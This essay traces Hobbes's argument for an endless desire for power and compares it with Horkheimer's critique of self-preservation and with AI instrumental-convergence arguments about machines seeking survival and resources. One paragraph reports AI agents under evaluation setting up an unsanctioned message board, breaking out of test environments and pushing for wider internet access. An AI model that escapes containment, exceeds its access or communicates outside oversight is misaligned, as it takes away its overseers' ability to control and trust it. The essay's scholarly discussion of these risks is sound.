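# Hobbes's "power after power" as a possible common source of critical theory and AI power-seeking arguments

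## The three arguments and what a common source would mean

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people in general have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power," which ends only when they die. By power he meant a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good, so riches, friends and a good reputation count as well as command over other people. He thought greed explains some of this desire, but the more general cause is that people cannot be sure of keeping what they need to live well unless they get more.

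Two much later bodies of writing contain something like this claim. In the 1930s and 1940s the German philosopher Max Horkheimer described a modern outlook that had become dominated by self-preservation, and named Hobbes among the thinkers who had made it into a system. From about 2008, writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) argued that a capable machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and gather resources. Whether both go back to Hobbes, as the resemblance might suggest, depends partly on which sense of "go back to" one has in mind.

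Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote *Leviathan* in Paris, where he had fled in 1640 as England moved towards civil war. In it he defends strong government, and the desire for power is part of his argument because he held that competition for riches, honour and command inclines people to fight. He had two reasons for thinking that people want power, which are easy to confuse. The general-means argument is that power is worth having because it serves whatever ends a person has or may come to have. The security argument is that people cannot protect the power they have without getting more, because others may take it. The general-means argument applies even to a man alone on an island, who has a use for tools and stored food whatever he plans to do next, but the security argument applies to him only once somebody else lands.

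In 1930 Horkheimer (1895–1973) became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, which had begun as a Marxist study group. In 1937 he named the institute's social philosophy critical theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, the critical theorist studies society itself and examines how the economic order shapes people's thinking, including that of scientists, in order to help free them from the suffering that order causes. In the 1940s Horkheimer and his colleague Theodor Adorno turned to criticizing instrumental reason, which is reason understood only as a way to fit means to ends, not as a way to judge which ends are worth having. Horkheimer thought that people who reason only in this way end up with self-preservation as their only remaining end.

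Self-preservation is the effort of a person or thing to go on existing. Horkheimer, in *Egoism and the Freedom Movement* (1936), wrote that Hobbes and Spinoza had systematically worked out a view of nature on which self-preservation is the highest good, and that this view matched "the social condition of the bourgeois individual." Bourgeois here is a Marxist term for a society of private owners who compete in markets. Horkheimer used the word self-preservation very broadly. In his essay *The End of Reason* (1941), it covers the efforts of the upper classes to keep their privileges, and it can even require a man's death. On Horkheimer's account, someone who dies for the state that guarantees his children's inheritance does not act against self-preservation, because his property carries something of him forward. Jean (2019), in *From absolutism to fascism*, notes a similar difference between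 Hobbes and *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which Horkheimer wrote with Adorno. Hobbes was concerned with a man preserving his own life, whereas Horkheimer and Adorno included preserving the ego, the sense of being a separate self. Two writers can therefore both treat self-preservation as central but disagree about what is being preserved.

The AI argument took shape in two short papers. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. This is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in existence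 and keeping their goals from being changed. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom argued that a machine could place no final value on its own existence and still have a reason to stay in existence, if being around later would let it do more for its goal.

Survival and resources are not quite the same as power, and the difference matters when tracing the argument's source. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that the concept of power has little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or in Bostrom's, and that later writers gave it a larger one. Among them was Joseph Carlsmith, who argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so AI systems with problematic objectives will by default have incentives to seek it. Tarsney himself treats survival, resources and information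 as ways of having power, because each adds to what an agent can achieve. That brings the AI argument closer to Hobbes's broad definition, but in the wording of 2022 and 2025. A historian tracing the argument's origin also has to consider the wording Omohundro and Bostrom used in their papers of 2007 and 2012.

### Three senses of "common source"

Descent by citation means that a later writer took the argument from Hobbes's text and says so, with quotations and footnotes as the evidence. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), a study of how artificial agents might learn to cooperate, quotes the sentence about "power after power" in discussing Hobbes's theory of desire, cites *Leviathan*, and goes on to apply Hobbes's view of the universe to AI. These citations show that its author had Hobbes in mind, but they don't show what Omohundro had been reading twelve years earlier.

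A writer may also cite Hobbes either to adopt his reasoning or to explain the outlook it represents. Horkheimer's 1936 essay is closer to the second, since it names Hobbes while tracing an idea of human nature to the society that produced it. The citation shows that Horkheimer was familiar with Hobbes, but not how much of his own argument rests on Hobbes's.

Descent through intermediaries means that a later writer took the argument from others who had it from Hobbes, and may never have read *Leviathan*. Showing this would require a documented chain of readers, each of whom used the one before. Single links are often easy to find. Where Horkheimer discusses Hobbes and Spinoza, he cites in a footnote two earlier historians of ideas, Wilhelm Dilthey and Bernhard Groethuysen, so part of his picture of the period probably came through them. Bostrom credits Omohundro with two pioneering papers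 and says that the underlying idea is the same, but this link goes back only to 2008.

To trace the argument back to Hobbes, a historian has to identify every writer who passed it on and show that each one passed on this particular argument, about the endless pursuit of power. Hobbes is also famous for his account of the social contract and his picture of life without government, and a later theorist might have passed either of those on to economists or computer scientists without the argument about power. Hobbes's influence on modern thought may well be so wide that everyone has absorbed some of it, but a historian can't check that claim without knowing which people read him.

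An independent parallel is a case in which two writers reached the same argument without either depending on a shared source. Direct proof is rare because writers don't cite books they didn't use, so the case for a parallel has to be indirect. A researcher looks for quotations and a chain of readers, finds none where they would be expected, and then shows that the writer could easily have reached the argument from materials already at hand.

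The general-means argument is easy to reach. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains the AI version with the example of motorists, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. Anyone who has planned a journey could think of this. Similarity alone therefore establishes neither kind of descent, because two people can draw the same sound inference separately, just as they can separately prove the same theorem.

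Scholars who reconstruct the family tree of old manuscripts face a related difficulty. When two copies of a text share a correct reading, this is weak evidence that they are closely related, because the original had the correct reading too. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence. The reference work Stemmatology, in its entry *Error*, describes "conjunctive errors", the shared mistakes that point to a common ancestor. The entry on the *Common errors method* adds that the mistakes must not have arisen separately. A strange mistake is therefore better evidence than a slip that any tired scribe might make.

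The rule also applies to arguments. A shared sound inference is even weaker evidence of a common source than a correct reading shared by manuscripts, because scribes got that reading from some earlier copy, while philosophers can reach a sound inference by thinking about the subject.

A shared peculiarity or a shared mistake would be evidence of a common source. The "power after power" sentence is in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*. If a writer on AI and a second writer both credited it to chapter 10, where Hobbes defines power, one would suspect copying. An example of a peculiarity is Hobbes's remark that kings who have made their power secure go on to want something new, such as fame from conquest, ease, or admiration for their skill in some art. Nothing in the logic of means and ends requires this, so if the same sequence appeared in a theory of machine behaviour, it would need an explanation.

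Some shared weaknesses are poorer evidence of a common source than they seem. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates Bostrom's definition into the claim that certain things would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the step from the first claim to the second needs its own defence, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others to one. A critic could accuse Hobbes of moving just as quickly from a reason that people have for seeking power to an inclination that they all share. But people often make this mistake independently, so the manuscript scholars would give it little weight even if both Hobbes and Bostrom made it.

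Shared vocabulary needs the same caution, and it should be checked against what each writer cites. In "Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas", Quentin Skinner warned against finding a doctrine in an author because of a chance similarity of terms. The Oxford Faculty of History's *Article Review* treats the essay as a founding text of the modern discipline. "Instrumental reason" is Horkheimer's target and also one of the keywords Bostrom chose for his paper. Both writers also use the phrase "objective reason", but Bostrom uses it in discussing the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who had asked whether some preferences are irrational in themselves, and cites him.

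### Whether AI systems do seek power

The history of the argument cannot settle whether AI systems do seek power. The argument could be right or wrong whether writers on AI risk copied it from *Leviathan* or had never heard of Hobbes. Carlsmith explicitly does not infer that AIs will seek power from the fact that humans do. His premise is that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so believing that Hobbes misjudged human beings is not a reason to reject it.

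People who debate whether AI agents would seek power argue about other things. Thorstad says that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but doubts that it helps much with prediction, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. Observed behaviour is also relevant. In August 2026 researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had set up an unsanctioned message board and broken out of their test environments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access, often on the grounds that it might be generally useful.

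## How Hobbes derives the endless pursuit of power

Hobbes states his conclusion about "power after power" in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, but he spreads the reasons over four chapters, and some of them come after the conclusion. In logical order, the argument has nine steps:

1. Chapter 6: People call good whatever they desire, and nothing is good apart from someone's desiring it.
2. Chapter 6: Happiness in this life, which Hobbes calls felicity, is continual success in getting what one desires. It is never a settled calm, because a living person always has desires and fears.
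3. Chapter 10: A person's power is his present means to obtain some future apparent good.
4. Chapter 10: People can use riches, friends and reputation to get more power, so power tends to grow once someone has it.
5. Chapter 11: Desire has no final end at which it rests, so people want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones.
6. Chapter 13: People are so nearly equal that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with allies.
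7. Chapter 13: People quarrel from competition for things they cannot share, from diffidence (distrust of one another), and from glory, the wish for others to value them highly.
8. Chapter 13: Where no common power protects them, the most reasonable way for people to make themselves safe is to strike first and master others, until nobody is left who could endanger them.
9. Chapter 11: A person therefore cannot be sure of keeping his present power and means to live well unless he gets more.

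From these Hobbes concludes that all mankind has a restless desire for power, which ends only in death.

The numbering is a reconstruction. Hobbes asserts the ninth step in chapter 11 but does not explain it until chapter 13. The two chapters can safely be linked because Hobbes makes almost the same claim in the later one and adds the reason. He argues there that people who would gladly live "within modest bounds" could not survive for long by defence alone, so they too must increase their power over others.

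### What people want power for

Hobbes explains desire as a small beginning of movement towards something. A person calls a thing good because he desires it, and the same things do not always please even the same person, because his body keeps changing. People have to judge by what they can foresee, so Hobbes calls a good "apparent" when its foreseeable benefits outweigh its foreseeable harms.

The definition of power therefore doesn't specify what people want. In chapter 11 Hobbes mentions desires as different as ease, knowledge, praise, fame after death and military command. Someone who wants leisure for study has a use for money and protection, and so does someone who wants to lead an army. The general-means argument depends only on their having a use for the same means.

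Hobbes divides powers into natural and instrumental. Natural powers are outstanding abilities of body or mind, such as strength, prudence or eloquence. Instrumental powers include riches, reputation, friends and good luck. People acquire these through their abilities or by fortune, and then use them to acquire more. Hobbes compares the growth of power to heavy bodies, which move faster the further they go. A reputation for power attracts people who need protection. Riches bring a man friends and servants if he gives generously, but expose him to envy and make him a target if he gives nothing away.

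### "Cannot assure"

In chapter 11, Hobbes argues that even a man who could be content with a moderate power will seek more, because he "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he already has. Hobbes accepts that some men seek more power because they hope for greater delight than they have already had, or because a moderate power cannot content them, but he writes that this is "not always" the cause.

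Living well means more than surviving. Earlier in the chapter, Hobbes says that people's voluntary actions aim at both getting a contented life and securing it. Someone with plenty to eat may still work hard to protect his house, his position or his free time.

Hobbes must be thinking mainly of dangers from subjects and rivals, because his next example is kings, who secure their power by laws at home and wars abroad. The sentence itself does not mention other people, and taken alone it could be about bad harvests or illness, which would also worry a man living by himself. In chapter 13, Hobbes says that anyone who plants, sows or builds can expect others to join forces to take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. The invaders then face the same danger from somebody else.

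### Which steps each argument needs

The general-means argument uses the first five steps. They explain why a person with any desires would want some power and would go on wanting it all his life. They do not explain why he would want more and more of it, because endless desires need a lasting supply, which does not have to grow. A man whose orchard feeds him every year will want apples each autumn until he dies, and the same orchard will satisfy him each time.

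He might want a reserve in case the harvest fails, but some finite reserve would be enough for any reasonable purpose, because the weather does not get worse when he stores more. A rival, however, might well store more in response. Hobbes therefore needs the security argument (which uses steps 6 to 9) to get from a lasting desire for power to a desire for more of it.

The security argument also depends on the general-means argument, since a man who had no use for his power would have no reason to protect it. It does not fully establish Hobbes's conclusion either, because a man who strikes first has to keep mastering others only until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him." Hobbes thinks people without a government almost never reach that point, because they are too nearly equal. In his earlier book *De Cive* (1642), he says that victory cannot end a war among equals, and that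 it would be a miracle if even the strongest man lived to old age.

Kings sometimes do secure their power, and then turn to the new desires Hobbes lists in chapter 11. A king who fights for fame is still seeking power. A king who has settled into a life of ease may have mostly stopped seeking it, although he still has desires. So Hobbes's reasons don't fully support his claim that the pursuit ends "only in death." He shows that desire never ends and that people in danger need more power, but not that people out of danger will keep seeking more.

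### An illustration: two neighbours

The numbers in this example do not come from Hobbes. Ruth and Tom are neighbours who each need 10 units of grain to survive the year, and either can grow more by working longer. Whoever has more grain can feed more helpers, and so can take everything the other has. Nobody else is there to stop them.

If Ruth lived alone, she could stop at 10 units of grain. With Tom next door, 10 is enough only while he has no more than 10. If he grows 11, he can take her grain and she will starve, so she grows 12. That puts Tom in danger, so he grows 13, and she grows 14. No amount is safe for Ruth, because Tom can always threaten her by having one unit more. They keep growing more even though neither needs more than 10 or has become greedy. By the time each has 50 units, they are as evenly matched as they were at 10, but each has five times as much grain to grow.

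The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose that to get past Ruth's wall, Tom would need at least twice as much grain as she has, and that his land can never yield more than 30. Then she can stop at 16, because Tom would need 32. If a magistrate reliably punished theft, both neighbours could stop at 10. This is Hobbes's own remedy. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he says that people will rely on their own strength if there is no common power, or none great enough for their security.

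Ruth could also end the race by attacking Tom while she is ahead, which is what Hobbes means by anticipation. This would work if they were the only two people in the world, but Ruth has many other neighbours, and the attack would give them a reason to unite against her.

### How the earlier versions differ

Hobbes had already described an endless pursuit of power in *The Elements of Law*, which he finished in 1640, but he explained it differently. He argues there that all delight is appetite and that appetite is always for something further, so people can be content only while they are making progress. As they gain riches, honours or other power, their appetite grows. When they reach the top in one kind of power, they turn to another, as long as they think themselves behind anyone in anything. His examples are the Roman emperors Nero, who took up music and poetry, and Commodus, who took up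 fighting as a gladiator.

Insecurity plays no part in that passage, since even an emperor whom nobody threatened could want to be the best musician in Rome. In the next chapter of the *Elements*, Hobbes also makes power relative. Because one man's power hinders the effects of another's, he says, power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another," and equal powers destroy each other. By this standard, Ruth could increase her power either by growing more grain or by burning Tom's.

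Hobbes already makes both of his later arguments in *De Cive*. He says that people seek company for gain or glory, and that although they can get many benefits by helping one another, they can get them better by dominion, or ruling over others. Without fear, they would therefore be more eager to rule than to join a society. This is a general-means argument for having power over people. In this passage, fear leads people to form lasting societies, which differs from its effect in chapter 11 of *Leviathan*.

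A little later he gives the security argument. He describes a temperate man, who allows others as much as he claims for himself, and a fiery one, who thinks himself superior and demands respect. Without government, both are willing to do harm, but the temperate man only because he has to defend himself, his liberty and his goods against the fiery one. Hobbes also advises anyone who has an enemy at his mercy to secure the enemy's obedience at once. Letting the enemy go would be absurd, because he would grow strong again and might win the next fight.

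In the preface, Hobbes considers the objection that his theory makes all men wicked, and wicked by nature. He accepts from scripture that all men are wicked, but denies that his theory implies they are so by nature. Even if the wicked were fewer than the good, he argues, nobody could tell them apart, so the most honest people would still have to suspect, anticipate and subjugate others. As evidence, he notes that even in well-governed countries travellers carry swords and householders lock their chests for fear of their own servants.

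The security argument was older than *Leviathan* (1651), but there Hobbes first used it to explain the desire for "power after power." The modern *Three-Text Edition of Thomas Hobbes's Political Theory*, which matches the versions chapter by chapter, pairs chapter 7 of the *Elements* with chapter 6 of *Leviathan*. In both chapters Hobbes says that felicity lies in continuing to succeed, but his discussion of felicity in chapter 6 omits the earlier remark that appetite grows with riches. When he returns to the subject in chapter 11, he makes the need for security the main reason for seeking more power. Some of the kings in chapter 11 also come to want admiration for their skill in an art, as Nero and Commodus do in the *Elements*, but unlike those emperors they secure their power first.

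The change matters because the two explanations apply to different people. Restlessness and rivalry would drive someone who minds being second, but insecurity gives even a calm person who does not care about rank a reason to seek power, if others can rob him.

### Power that depends on other people

Hobbes also changed what he meant by power. Field (2014) argues in *Hobbes and the Question of Power* that in the *Elements* and *De Cive* a person's power consists of his own abilities. In the *Elements*, for example, riches deserve honour only as signs of the abilities that won them. In *Leviathan* Hobbes defines power by what it can achieve, so its origin no longer matters. Someone with an undeserved reputation for strength has real power, because people will still support or obey him. Scientific knowledge gives a person only a little power, because few others recognise it.

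Field gives the example of two people racing for an apple. In a properly refereed race, the faster runner gets it, but otherwise the slower runner may have friends who will block the faster runner, or enough money to buy the apple.

This reading helps the general-means argument answer an objection from the political theorist Barry Hindess. He argued that people want very different things and need very different means to get them, so Hobbes had no right to treat power as a single thing that one can have more or less of. Field answers that the support of other people is close to a means to everything, because supporters will help with whatever one turns out to want. Support is not perfectly general, since friends who are lawyers are no help in a street fight. But it is general enough for staying safe and being free to pursue later desires, which is what chapter 11 is about.

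It also gives another reason why nobody's power is secure. According to Field, support attracts more support, since people want to befriend someone who has many friends and are afraid to annoy someone who has henchmen. Support can also be lost in the same way, because people who suspect that others are about to desert a leader will hurry to desert him too. A following is therefore less secure than grain in a barn, since a leader can lose it because of a rumour, without anyone taking it from him.

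Robison, in *The Appearance of Power in Hobbes' Leviathan*, divides scholars into individualists, who think power belongs to single human beings, and relationists, who think it exists only between people. Among the relationists, Philip Pettit holds that when resources are limited, people care about having more than their competitors. Samantha Frost locates power in all the conditions that together produce an action, so no one person is its source. Robison takes a middle position, arguing that power belongs to an individual, since Hobbes writes of a man's power as "his" present means, but appears only to somebody else who recognises him as having it.

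The definition of power in chapter 10 fits the individualists' reading better. A castaway's tools are present means to future goods, whether or not anyone sees them. Field's claim that all power in *Leviathan* is social concerns people who live among others, whose plans depend at least on others not obstructing them. The general-means argument can rest on the definition alone, but the security argument needs the social facts, which also give people another way to be safe. In chapter 11 Hobbes says that a man who fears oppression will either strike first or look for help in society. Tom could seek a stronger neighbour's protection and let Ruth grow as much grain as she likes.

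### Whether one person's gain is another's loss

Read (1991) points out in *Thomas Hobbes* that the definition of power in *Leviathan* does not require power to be zero-sum, where one person's gain is always an equal loss for others. Hobbes seems to treat power as zero-sum in the *Elements*, and many commentators take for granted that it is. If it were, people who wanted power would also be wanting others to have less.

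Read then considers whether each of the three causes of quarrel is zero-sum. Glory is, because one person can be superior only if someone else is inferior. Gain need not be zero-sum, because people can become richer through trade and farming without making anyone poorer. Safety is even less zero-sum, because peace makes both sides safer. Hobbes says that people who fight are "principally" trying to preserve themselves, so most of them want things they could all have together.

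Sometimes the conflict comes from the means people choose. Two people who want leisure could both enjoy it, but if one gets it by enslaving the other, his gain is the other's loss. More often, on Read's account, the conflict comes from a lack of trust. Without a government to enforce agreements, people have to act as though every gain by someone else were a loss to themselves, so almost everyone loses. Ruth and Tom with 50 units each are both well prepared for a famine, but neither is any safer from the other. Under a magistrate, they could each have the same 50 units and no reason to worry about the other's supply.

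Read finds that Hobbes goes back to zero-sum language once there is a government. Hobbes says that the power of subjects vanishes in the presence of the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme authority, but also that a monarch's riches and strength come only from those of his subjects. Read resolves this by suggesting that Hobbes has two kinds of power in mind. The first is the subjects' own muscles, brains and money, which they keep and can all increase together. The second is the right to command, which people create by agreement and give entirely to the sovereign, so the subjects lack whatever part of it the sovereign has. Read compares this to a bank, where the same money counts both as the customer's deposit and as the bank's loan.

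If Read is right, competition in Hobbes's account comes mostly from people's circumstances rather than from the nature of power. That fits the "cannot assure" sentence well, since a change of circumstances could give people the assurance they lack.

### Whether vanity is the root

The political philosopher Leo Strauss thought the desire for power had a deeper cause than circumstances. In *The Political Philosophy of Hobbes* (1936), he traced it to vanity, the pleasure people take in contemplating their own superiority. In a passage Robison quotes, Strauss calls the "irrational striving after power" man's natural appetite and holds that people are enemies because each offends the others by wanting to surpass them.

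Much in Hobbes supports him. In *De Cive* he says that every pleasure of the mind is either glory or leads back to it. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan* Hobbes describes glorying as the joy of imagining one's own power. In chapter 13 he says that people attack each other over trifles such as "a word, a smile, a different opinion," and that some enjoy conquest so much that they pursue it further than their safety requires.

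But in chapter 13 only "some" people are like this, and people fight mainly to preserve themselves and only occasionally for pleasure. The sentence about power after power is even harder for Strauss to explain, because Hobbes meant it to cover people who could be content with moderate power. Strauss did notice that Hobbes gave power a larger role, relative to honour, in his later work, and Field reports that Strauss took this as an attempt to hide the moral basis of the theory. Field thinks Hobbes simply changed his mind about how people get what they want. Field's explanation is better, because if Hobbes was hiding his real view, almost anything he wrote could count as evidence for it. Strauss's reading fits the *Elements*, where people seek power as long as they think anyone is ahead of them, much better than it fits chapter 11 of *Leviathan*.

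### Game-theoretic readings

Other readers have tried to show that people without much vanity would end up fighting too. They use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. David Gauthier, in *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), describes Hobbes's human beings as "self-maintaining engines" in a world full of things that help or hinder them. No finite amount of power can guarantee that they will succeed. It is therefore reasonable for each to seek more power so as not to be overcome, but the result, in Gauthier's words as Robison quotes them, is "a race which ensures that most are overcome."

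Gregory Kavka, in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986), distinguishes two kinds of people. Dominators want power over others for its own sake, and moderates want it only to protect their lives and possessions. Both have reason to strike first, but for different reasons, which some more invented numbers for Ruth and Tom can illustrate. Ruth gets 10 points for a year in which she lives peacefully on 10 units of grain, minus 2 if she does the extra work of storing more. She gets 5 extra points if she is a dominator and takes Tom's grain, but her total is 0 if he takes hers. If both of them store more, neither can rob the other.

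| Ruth's choice | Her score if Tom stops at 10 | Her score if Tom stores more and will rob her if he can |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Store more, as a moderate | 8 | 8 |
| Store more, as a dominator | 13 | 8 |

If Ruth is a dominator, she does better by storing more whatever Tom does. If Tom is one too, both will store more and score 8, although both would have scored 10 if they had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A moderate Ruth would stop if she were sure Tom wouldn't rob her, because she would score 10 instead of 8. She will store more only if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 5 chance that he will rob her, because stopping would then be worth less than 8 points on average.

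A few dominators are enough to create that much doubt. If Ruth has ten neighbours, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of being a dominator, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them is. Storing grain as a precaution also gives each neighbour more reason to worry about her, because they cannot tell whether she is a worried moderate or a dominator.

Hobbes's texts support Kavka's distinction well. *De Cive* contrasts temperate men with fiery ones, and its preface describes good people who cannot identify the wicked. Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* also distinguishes those who enjoy conquest from those who would rather be at ease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* gives a similar reading, in which a vain minority who enjoy exercising power provoke the rest into defending themselves in advance.

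Jean Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), doubted that fully rational people would fall into war so easily. Neighbours usually have to deal with each other again, and over time they gain more from peace than from robbery. On the scores above, a dominator who robs a neighbour gets 13 points in the first year but only 8 a year afterwards, if the neighbour responds by storing more. After three years the dominator has 29 points, compared with 30 for keeping the peace. Hampton concluded that the people in Hobbes's account fight because they are short-sighted.

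Her point depends on the victim surviving to respond. Tom needs his grain to live, so if Ruth takes all of it, he will be dead by the second year. Hobbes lists killing first among the ways competitors get what they want. Repeated dealings give people a good reason for peace if they can recover from a loss, but a much weaker one if the first defeat may kill them. The encyclopedia entry treats the question of why Hobbes's people fight as unsettled, and lists three main explanations: short-sightedness, a dilemma among rational people, and unruly passions.

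### Whether everyone seeks power or only some

Hobbes ascribes the desire for power to "all mankind," but he thinks some people act on it more than others. In chapter 11, he says that people who love ease, pleasure or knowledge are disposed to obey a common power. They then rely on someone else to protect them, so they have given up much of the pursuit of power. By contrast, he says that needy and hardy men, and those ambitious for military command, are inclined to keep wars going and stir up trouble.

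*War by Other Means?* (2018) collects evidence that Hobbes thought some of these troublemakers incurable. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he compares society to a building, and people whose stubborn passions "cannot be corrected" to stones too hard and irregular to fit into it. In the Latin edition, he doubts that a ruler could ever make it honourable to refuse a duel, because readiness to fight is a sign of courage and nature is stronger than laws. The article argues that some people are moderate by nature and satisfied with safety and comfort. Others will go on seeking power even under a government, which can at most give them reasons to behave civilly in public.

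The "all" of chapter 11 is therefore best read as a claim about everyone's situation. Only a few people want unlimited power for its own sake. The rest want enough to live well and be safe, but while they have no protector, how much is enough depends on what their most ambitious neighbours might do. Because they can't tell who the ambitious ones are, they have to keep up with everyone.

A government that protects its subjects removes most of this pressure from them, but not from rulers. *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that Hobbes thought sovereigns remain in a state of nature with one another because they have no common power above them. His farmer can stop acquiring power once there are courts and constables, but a king with strong neighbours cannot safely stop, however moderate he is.

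## Horkheimer's account of Hobbes and self-preservation

Horkheimer returned to Hobbes several times between 1930 and 1947, and his view of Hobbes changed. In 1930 he presented Hobbes as a man who trusted bourgeois society, but by 1947 he and Adorno were counting him among its "somber writers." In both periods Horkheimer was much more interested in Hobbes's views on self-preservation and obedience than in the argument of chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, that people cannot keep the power they have without getting more.

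### Natural law and ideology (1930)

Horkheimer published *Beginnings of the Bourgeois Philosophy of History* in the year he became director of the institute. According to a list of his collected writings at the University of Regensburg, the book's four chapters cover Machiavelli, natural law and ideology, utopias, and the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico. The book discusses Hobbes mainly in the chapter on natural law and ideology. Natural law means moral rules that people can supposedly discover by reason, whatever the laws of their country. An ideology, in Marxist usage, is a set of ideas that makes a particular social order look natural or just, and so helps whoever gains from that order.

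Röhrich (2013) begins a book subtitled "From Hobbes to Horkheimer" with Horkheimer's 1930 judgement that Hobbes was openly confident in the way bourgeois society is organised. According to Horkheimer, Hobbes saw this society as the goal of history and its basic laws as eternal laws of nature, and he held that obeying them is the highest moral duty and also guarantees happiness on earth.

Chapter 15 of *Leviathan* confirms some of this. Hobbes calls the laws of nature "immutable and eternal," and they include rules useful to merchants, such as keeping one's agreements. Another favours people who already own things, since it gives whatever can't be divided or shared to whoever had it first, or in some cases to the firstborn. Horkheimer complains that such rules may suit one kind of society without being eternal. If they are treated as eternal, anyone who objects to their results will seem to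 be arguing against reason.

Hobbes answered that war can never preserve life and peace can never destroy it. A medieval village needed peace as much as seventeenth-century London did, so at least the rules that keep the peace are not especially bourgeois. The rule about the firstborn mattered more to landed families than to merchants. The idea that history has a goal is also hard to find in Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* because he feared that states would fall apart.

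Horkheimer's judgment is about Hobbes's laws of nature, which are rules for how people can stop fighting. It doesn't address Hobbes's explanation of why people compete for power.

### Self-preservation as a law of nature (1936)

*Egoism and the Freedom Movement* is about a contradiction in bourgeois society, which depends on people pursuing their own interests while its moralists condemn selfishness. Horkheimer thought this condemnation was useful to the people at the top because it taught the poor to give up their claims but didn't interfere with the efforts of the mighty to gain power.

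In the essay, Horkheimer counted Hobbes among the philosophers who made self-preservation the highest good for everything in nature. He explained this doctrine as the result of a circular process. In a society of private owners, each person has to look after himself because nobody else will. Philosophers in such a society came to think of everything in nature as a separate thing whose law is to preserve itself. They believed they were being objective and were not consciously thinking of merchants. They then applied the same description to human beings, who are part of nature. A fact about one society thus came to look like a law of human behavior in every society.

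This charge fits Hobbes only loosely. In *De Cive*, he says that people avoid death by a natural impulse as strong as the one that makes a stone fall, but he does not think the stone is trying to preserve itself. In chapter 2 of *Leviathan*, he ridicules philosophers who taught that heavy bodies fall in order to conserve themselves. He says that people measure everything by themselves and so credit lifeless things with knowing what is good for them, "which is more than man has." This is close to the complaint Horkheimer made 285 years later. Hobbes's general law is that a moving body keeps moving until something stops it. Spinoza, whom Horkheimer names alongside Hobbes, did think that each thing strives to go on existing, so the charge fits him better.

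Horkheimer mentions that the Renaissance writers who held this view of nature, such as Bernardino Telesio, drew on ancient doctrines. If ancient philosophers already had the idea, modern markets cannot have produced it, although they might explain why it became popular again.

Even if Horkheimer was right about all of this, the argument of chapter 11 would mostly stand. Hobbes derives the desire for power from the facts that people have plans and that other people can ruin those plans, not from a law that everything preserves itself. A critic would have to show that those facts hold only in a bourgeois society, which is a separate dispute.

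Horkheimer comes nearest to Hobbes's reasoning in a passage that doesn't name Hobbes. He writes that as bourgeois society develops, free competition takes on the character of "a permanent state of war," and everyone drawn into it becomes more selfish and hostile in order to survive. Hobbes makes a similar point about the temperate man who has to defend himself against a fiery one. In both accounts, people who might otherwise have been harmless become dangerous because of their situation.

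But the war Horkheimer describes goes on under a government. He says private and criminal law keep the competition in balance so that society can go on functioning. Suppose Ruth and Tom, the two neighbours with the grain, have a magistrate who punishes theft. Ruth can no longer take Tom's grain, but she can sell hers so cheaply that he loses his farm, and the magistrate will do nothing about it. Hobbes's remedy stops robbery but was not meant to stop people from ruining each other legally, which is the kind of conflict Horkheimer had in mind.

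Horkheimer also explains gloomy views of human nature politically. He thought that writers who stressed people's "bestial" drives usually had an interest in oppression, while those who stressed that people can be educated were more likely to want emancipation. Hobbes fits this explanation in that he used the causes of quarrel to argue for strong government. He fits less well into the essay's larger story, in which optimists and pessimists alike condemn egoism, because he writes in chapter 13 that people's desires "are in themselves no sin." In this he resembles Bernard Mandeville (*The Fable of the Bees*), whom Horkheimer credits with admitting openly that society runs on private vices.

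Horkheimer names Hobbes three times in the first part of the essay. He refers first to Hobbes's doctrine that human nature is dangerously aggressive, which Rousseau opposed, then to the doctrine of self-preservation, and finally to Hobbes's disagreement with philosophers who believed in an innate morality. He doesn't quote *Leviathan* or discuss the pursuit of power in any of these passages.

### Reason as a tool (1941)

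In the English text of *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer does not name Hobbes. He argues that people had stopped expecting reason to tell them what is worth doing. They still valued it in business and war as a way to get what they already wanted, and in this sense it meant "the optimum adaptation of means to ends." When dictators appeal to reason, he says, they mean that they have the most tanks and that other people should be rational enough to give in.

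Horkheimer turned to John Locke, an English philosopher forty-four years younger than Hobbes, for a definition of reason. Locke noted that the word can refer to true principles, to deductions from them, or to a cause, especially a final cause, meaning a thing's purpose. He also listed four steps in reasoning: discovering truths, putting them in order, seeing their connections, and drawing the right conclusion. Horkheimer observes that his own contemporaries still accepted all of this except the final cause. They would call a man rational because he reasoned well, whatever his purposes.

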